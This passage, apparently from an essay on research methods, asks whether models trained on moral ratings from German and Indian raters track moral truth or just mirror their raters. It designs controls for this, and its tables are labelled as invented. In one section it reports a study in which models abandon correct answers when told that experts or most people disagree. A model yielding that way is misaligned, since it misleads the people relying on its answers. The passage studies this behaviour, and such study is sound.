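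So a model can learn to do better than its labellers, but this worked worst on the task most like training on moral ratings. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarises recent theory that student models inherit their teacher's systematic mistakes unless the data make correction possible. A bias that all rater pools share is a systematic mistake. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* also warns that human errors may be easier for future models to imitate than weaker models' errors are for today's models.

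Passing the factual control would be less impressive if the base model already had the answers. Modern training text contains many correct statements about continents, so the copies might answer correctly because the ratings failed to overwrite what the base model had learned. Using a model trained on text from before 1913 would make the test harder, because Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift only in 1912 and antibiotics came later. The company could describe the evidence in the question, such as matching fossils on both sides of an ocean, and see whether the copies drew the right conclusion when their raters had not.

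A method may also work on plain facts but fail when something more conspicuous competes with the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested techniques meant to draw accurate answers out of a model without reliable human labels. On political statements, most of the techniques sorted claims by political leaning instead of accuracy. None was reliable across the researchers' tests.

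Moral questions have many such competing features, so some of the factual questions should too. Evolution is a good subject in the United States, where 48% of people in a 2012 experiment agreed that humans developed from earlier species. When the question began "according to the theory of evolution", 72% agreed. Many Americans evidently knew the scientific answer but did not endorse it. A copy trained on their ratings would have to separate what is true from what its raters are willing to say, as it would on a moral question.

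### Good and bad pressure

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) compares factual and moral questions directly, but it doesn't vary the raters. Kim and Flanigan asked nine models 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two options. They then asked again, adding a note that gave no reasons but claimed that experts or most people favoured one option. Sometimes this was the answer in the benchmark's key, and sometimes it was the other option. The questions with notes produced 972,000 responses.

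The researchers calculated two rates. The beneficial compliance rate (BCR) is how often a model corrects a wrong answer when the note points to the right one. The harmful compliance rate (HCR) is how often it abandons a right answer when the note points to the wrong one. Their measure, compliance asymmetry, is

A = BCR / HCR.

A model that is equally likely to change a wrong answer and a right one under pressure has an *A* of 1. A higher value means that it corrects errors more readily than it abandons correct answers. GPT-4o, for example, corrected 20.9% of its factual errors under strong pressure and abandoned 6.4% of its correct answers, so its *A* was about 3.3.

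| Average of nine models, strong pressure | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right before any pressure | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| Beneficial compliance rate | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| Harmful compliance rate | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Compliance asymmetry (average of the models' ratios) | 1.58 | 1.04 |

On factual questions, the models as a group yielded to pressure more often when it was towards the right answer. On moral questions, the direction of the pressure made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason first raised the rate of yielding on moral questions to about 51% in both directions, and telling them to judge independently lowered it to about 17% in both. Neither instruction made the models significantly more selective about which pressure they yielded to.

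The first row of the table shows that the models' moral answers matched the key no more often than coin tosses would, which may explain the result. If a model's answers are unrelated to the key, the ones marked right and the ones marked wrong are in effect two random halves of the same set. The model should then give way equally often in both halves, so *A* should be close to 1 whatever happens inside the model. The result shows that these models had little grasp of what the key rewarded, at least in this format. It can't show how a model with good moral judgment would respond to pressure, though we might expect a model that tracks moral truth to resist being talked out of it.

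Kim and Flanigan also don't claim that the key records moral truth. The difference between factual and moral questions was only just significant (p = 0.049 in a one-sided test), and three of the nine models had a factual *A* below 1. The models are older, with GPT-4o among the strongest. The measure would still be useful in the company's experiment if the experiment used moral questions on which all pools agree and the copies usually agree. A copy that resisted bad pressure on those questions would have a stable view to defend, though that view could still be its raters' view.

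### Questions with a known framing effect

The third control tests whether the copies' agreement includes an error people are known to make. In the disease puzzle, for example, people tend to gamble when the options are worded as deaths but not when the same options are worded as lives saved. The company asks both copies each puzzle in both wordings.

The copies might agree with each other on each wording, but both switch from the certain option to the gamble when the wording changes. A simple count would record two agreements. But if the two wordings describe the same choice, at least one of the shared verdicts must be wrong. The copies then share a bias that came either from people or from the base model. The scrambled copies can help show which, because they learned nothing from the raters' choices.

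The company can also change the wording during training. It could have both pools rate puzzles that count deaths and the same puzzles reworded to count lives saved, then train separate copies of the model on each set of ratings. If copies trained on the first set favour gambles on new questions and copies trained on the second set don't, they learned their verdicts from the wording.

The company can then reword its contested moral questions in the same way. One version might describe what the father gains if his daughter takes him in, and the other what he loses if she refuses. A shared verdict that reverses between the two versions is not evidence of tracking. A verdict that stays the same has passed a test for one known bias, but it could still depend on others.

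### An invented result

The following numbers are invented. The company tests its copies on 200 yes-or-no questions. Most Germans and most Indians give the same answer to 80 of them (40%) and opposite answers to the other 120. The German and Indian copies agree on 170 questions (85%). The mixed copies, which learned from shuffled ratings, agree with each other on 168 (84%).

If each copy had mirrored its own pool perfectly, the two would have agreed on only 80 questions. Even if they agreed on all 80 of those, they must also have agreed on at least 90 of the contested ones, and on each of these one copy went against most of its own raters. But the mixed copies agreed on only two fewer questions, so this base model and method produce about 85% agreement even without separate pools. We therefore can't treat the agreement rate by itself as evidence against mirroring, or infer from it what the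 raters taught.

The figures also don't prove that the pools had no effect. If we treat the two percentages as coming from separate samples, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 7 percentage points, so an equivalence test with a 5-point margin would fail. Using the same 200 questions for all the copies should make the comparison more precise.

Suppose the scrambled copies give the same verdict as the German and Indian copies on 162 of the 170 questions. Then the raters can have changed at most eight of the shared verdicts, so the main cause of the agreement is a shared source.

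Suppose instead that the scrambled copies give the opposite verdict on 75 of the 170, including 50 contested questions. Then each country's ratings have moved its copy to the same new verdict on those 50, although most people in one of the countries reject it. The base model and training method can't explain the change, because the scrambled copies had both. Most likely, the two pools taught their copies either something true or the same mistake. If 30 of the 50 verdicts reverse when the company rewords the question, 20 of the 200 questions remain as possible cases of tracking.

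The table shows what each kind of result supports on a single yes-or-no question, assuming each copy has passed a check that it learned from its own raters.

| Most raters in the two pools | The two copies | With or against their raters | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | Both with | No explanation over another |
| Agree | Agree | Both against | Tracking or a shared source, and evidence against mirroring |
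| Agree | Differ | One with, one against | Noise in training or measurement |
| Differ | Agree | One with, one against | Tracking, shared human bias or a shared source, and evidence against mirroring |
| Differ | Differ | Both with | Mirroring |
| Differ | Differ | Both against | Noise, or a mistake such as a mistranslated question |

The controls matter most in the fourth row. If the scrambled copies give the same verdict, the best explanation is a shared source. If they don't, and the verdict reverses when the wording changes, the best explanation is shared bias. If neither happens and the copies also passed the factual control, tracking becomes more probable, though a bias that the rewording didn't reveal would produce the same result.

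### Adding more ratings

A single rate of agreement doesn't show whether the copies are still changing, so the company can train new copies on increasing numbers of ratings from each pool and plot how often they agree on contested questions. These figures are invented too.

| Ratings from each pool | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model, agreement falls | 86% | 70% | 40% | 15% | Each pool's opinions gradually replace the base model's verdicts |
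| Same base model, agreement stays level | 86% | 85% | 86% | 85% | A shared source, if the verdicts match the scrambled copies' |
| Separate base models, agreement rises | 52% | 61% | 73% | 82% | The pools are teaching both copies the same thing |

The last pattern would be the most interesting, because the copies would start apart and converge as they learned from people who disagree, but a shared bias could still produce it. The level pattern is ambiguous unless the company also checks that each copy is getting better at predicting its own pool's answers to related questions.

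Falling agreement doesn't prove the earlier verdict was mere habit, either. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a student much larger than its labeller often became more accurate at first, then less accurate as it learned the labeller's errors, sometimes before it had seen all the data once. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise advises against excessive training on flawed labels. The German and Indian copies might therefore share a correct verdict after 4,000 ratings and lose it by 64,000.

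OpenAI's researchers could find the best moment to stop training the student only by checking it against the correct answers, which they acknowledged was cheating. A contested moral question has no answer key, so the company can report the whole curve but cannot independently tell which point on it is closest to the truth.

### Asking the raters to think again

The company can also check whether raters move towards a verdict that the copies share when they learn more and think harder, as they might if the verdict is correct. A suitable method is deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains that the method aims to find out what a representative group would think if its members had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. Researchers poll the group before and after it deliberates.

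Deliberation often changes average opinions substantially, and participants learn measurable facts. Opponents can also move closer together on complicated policies, which *DeliberationBench* distinguishes from issues that are mainly symbols of identity. A question about pensions and spare rooms may therefore suit the experiment better than one about homosexuality or religious law.

Germans and Indians should deliberate separately, so that neither group can adopt the other's view. Nobody should tell them the copies' verdict or how other people voted. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged a personal conflict and then saw what share of other people agreed with them, how certain those people were, both or neither. They could then revise their judgment. Someone who changes sides after seeing such figures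 may have learned only which view is popular. The new experiment should also include a group that sees no figures, because some people will change their answer just because they are asked twice.

Suppose the copies agree that the daughter may not refuse, and that the share of Germans who hold this view rises from 30% to 45% after deliberation. Suppose also that it rises from 30% to 33% in a group of Germans who answer twice without deliberating. Deliberation then accounts for about 12 points of the increase. If Indians, most of whom already agreed, also become more convinced, both groups have moved towards the copies' verdict. If Germans move towards it and Indians move away, the two groups may just be moving towards each other's views, which wouldn't be evidence that the copies were right.

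The company has to record individual changes as well as averages. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analysed three large deliberative polls and found that participants changed places relative to one another instead of all shifting together. The support people expressed in discussion strongly predicted how opinions changed, especially when speakers justified their arguments well. Good reasons seem to matter, but group approval may too. Some raters should therefore read the same facts and arguments alone. If their opinions change as much as those of raters who talked, social pressure is a less likely cause.

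Some philosophers equate moral truth with the outcome of informed reflection. For them, movement in both countries towards the copies' verdict would be quite direct evidence that the verdict is correct. It would be weaker evidence for a realist, because people can reflect carefully from a mistaken starting point. The company also chooses which facts and arguments people read, and a one-sided selection could lead both groups to any verdict the company preferred.

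### A bias with no inconsistency

Suppose people everywhere overrate family ties by about the same amount, however the question is worded and however long they think about it. German and Indian raters still disagree about the father, because the Germans also care more about the daughter's independence. But the copies trained on each pool both learn to overrate family, and both return the verdict that she may not refuse.

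This verdict would pass every test. The scrambled copies wouldn't share it, because it came from the ratings. The copies would do well on the factual questions, since the mistake isn't about facts, and rewording the case wouldn't change their answer. More ratings could strengthen the bias in both copies, and deliberation could persuade more Germans to accept the verdict, because appeals to family would seem stronger to them than they were. A base model trained on separate text wouldn't help, because people with the same bias wrote that text too.

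If everyone were biased toward family, the company would see the same results as it would if the daughter really had a duty to take her father in. A philosopher might still find an argument that family matters less than everyone thinks, but the people judging that argument would have the same bias.
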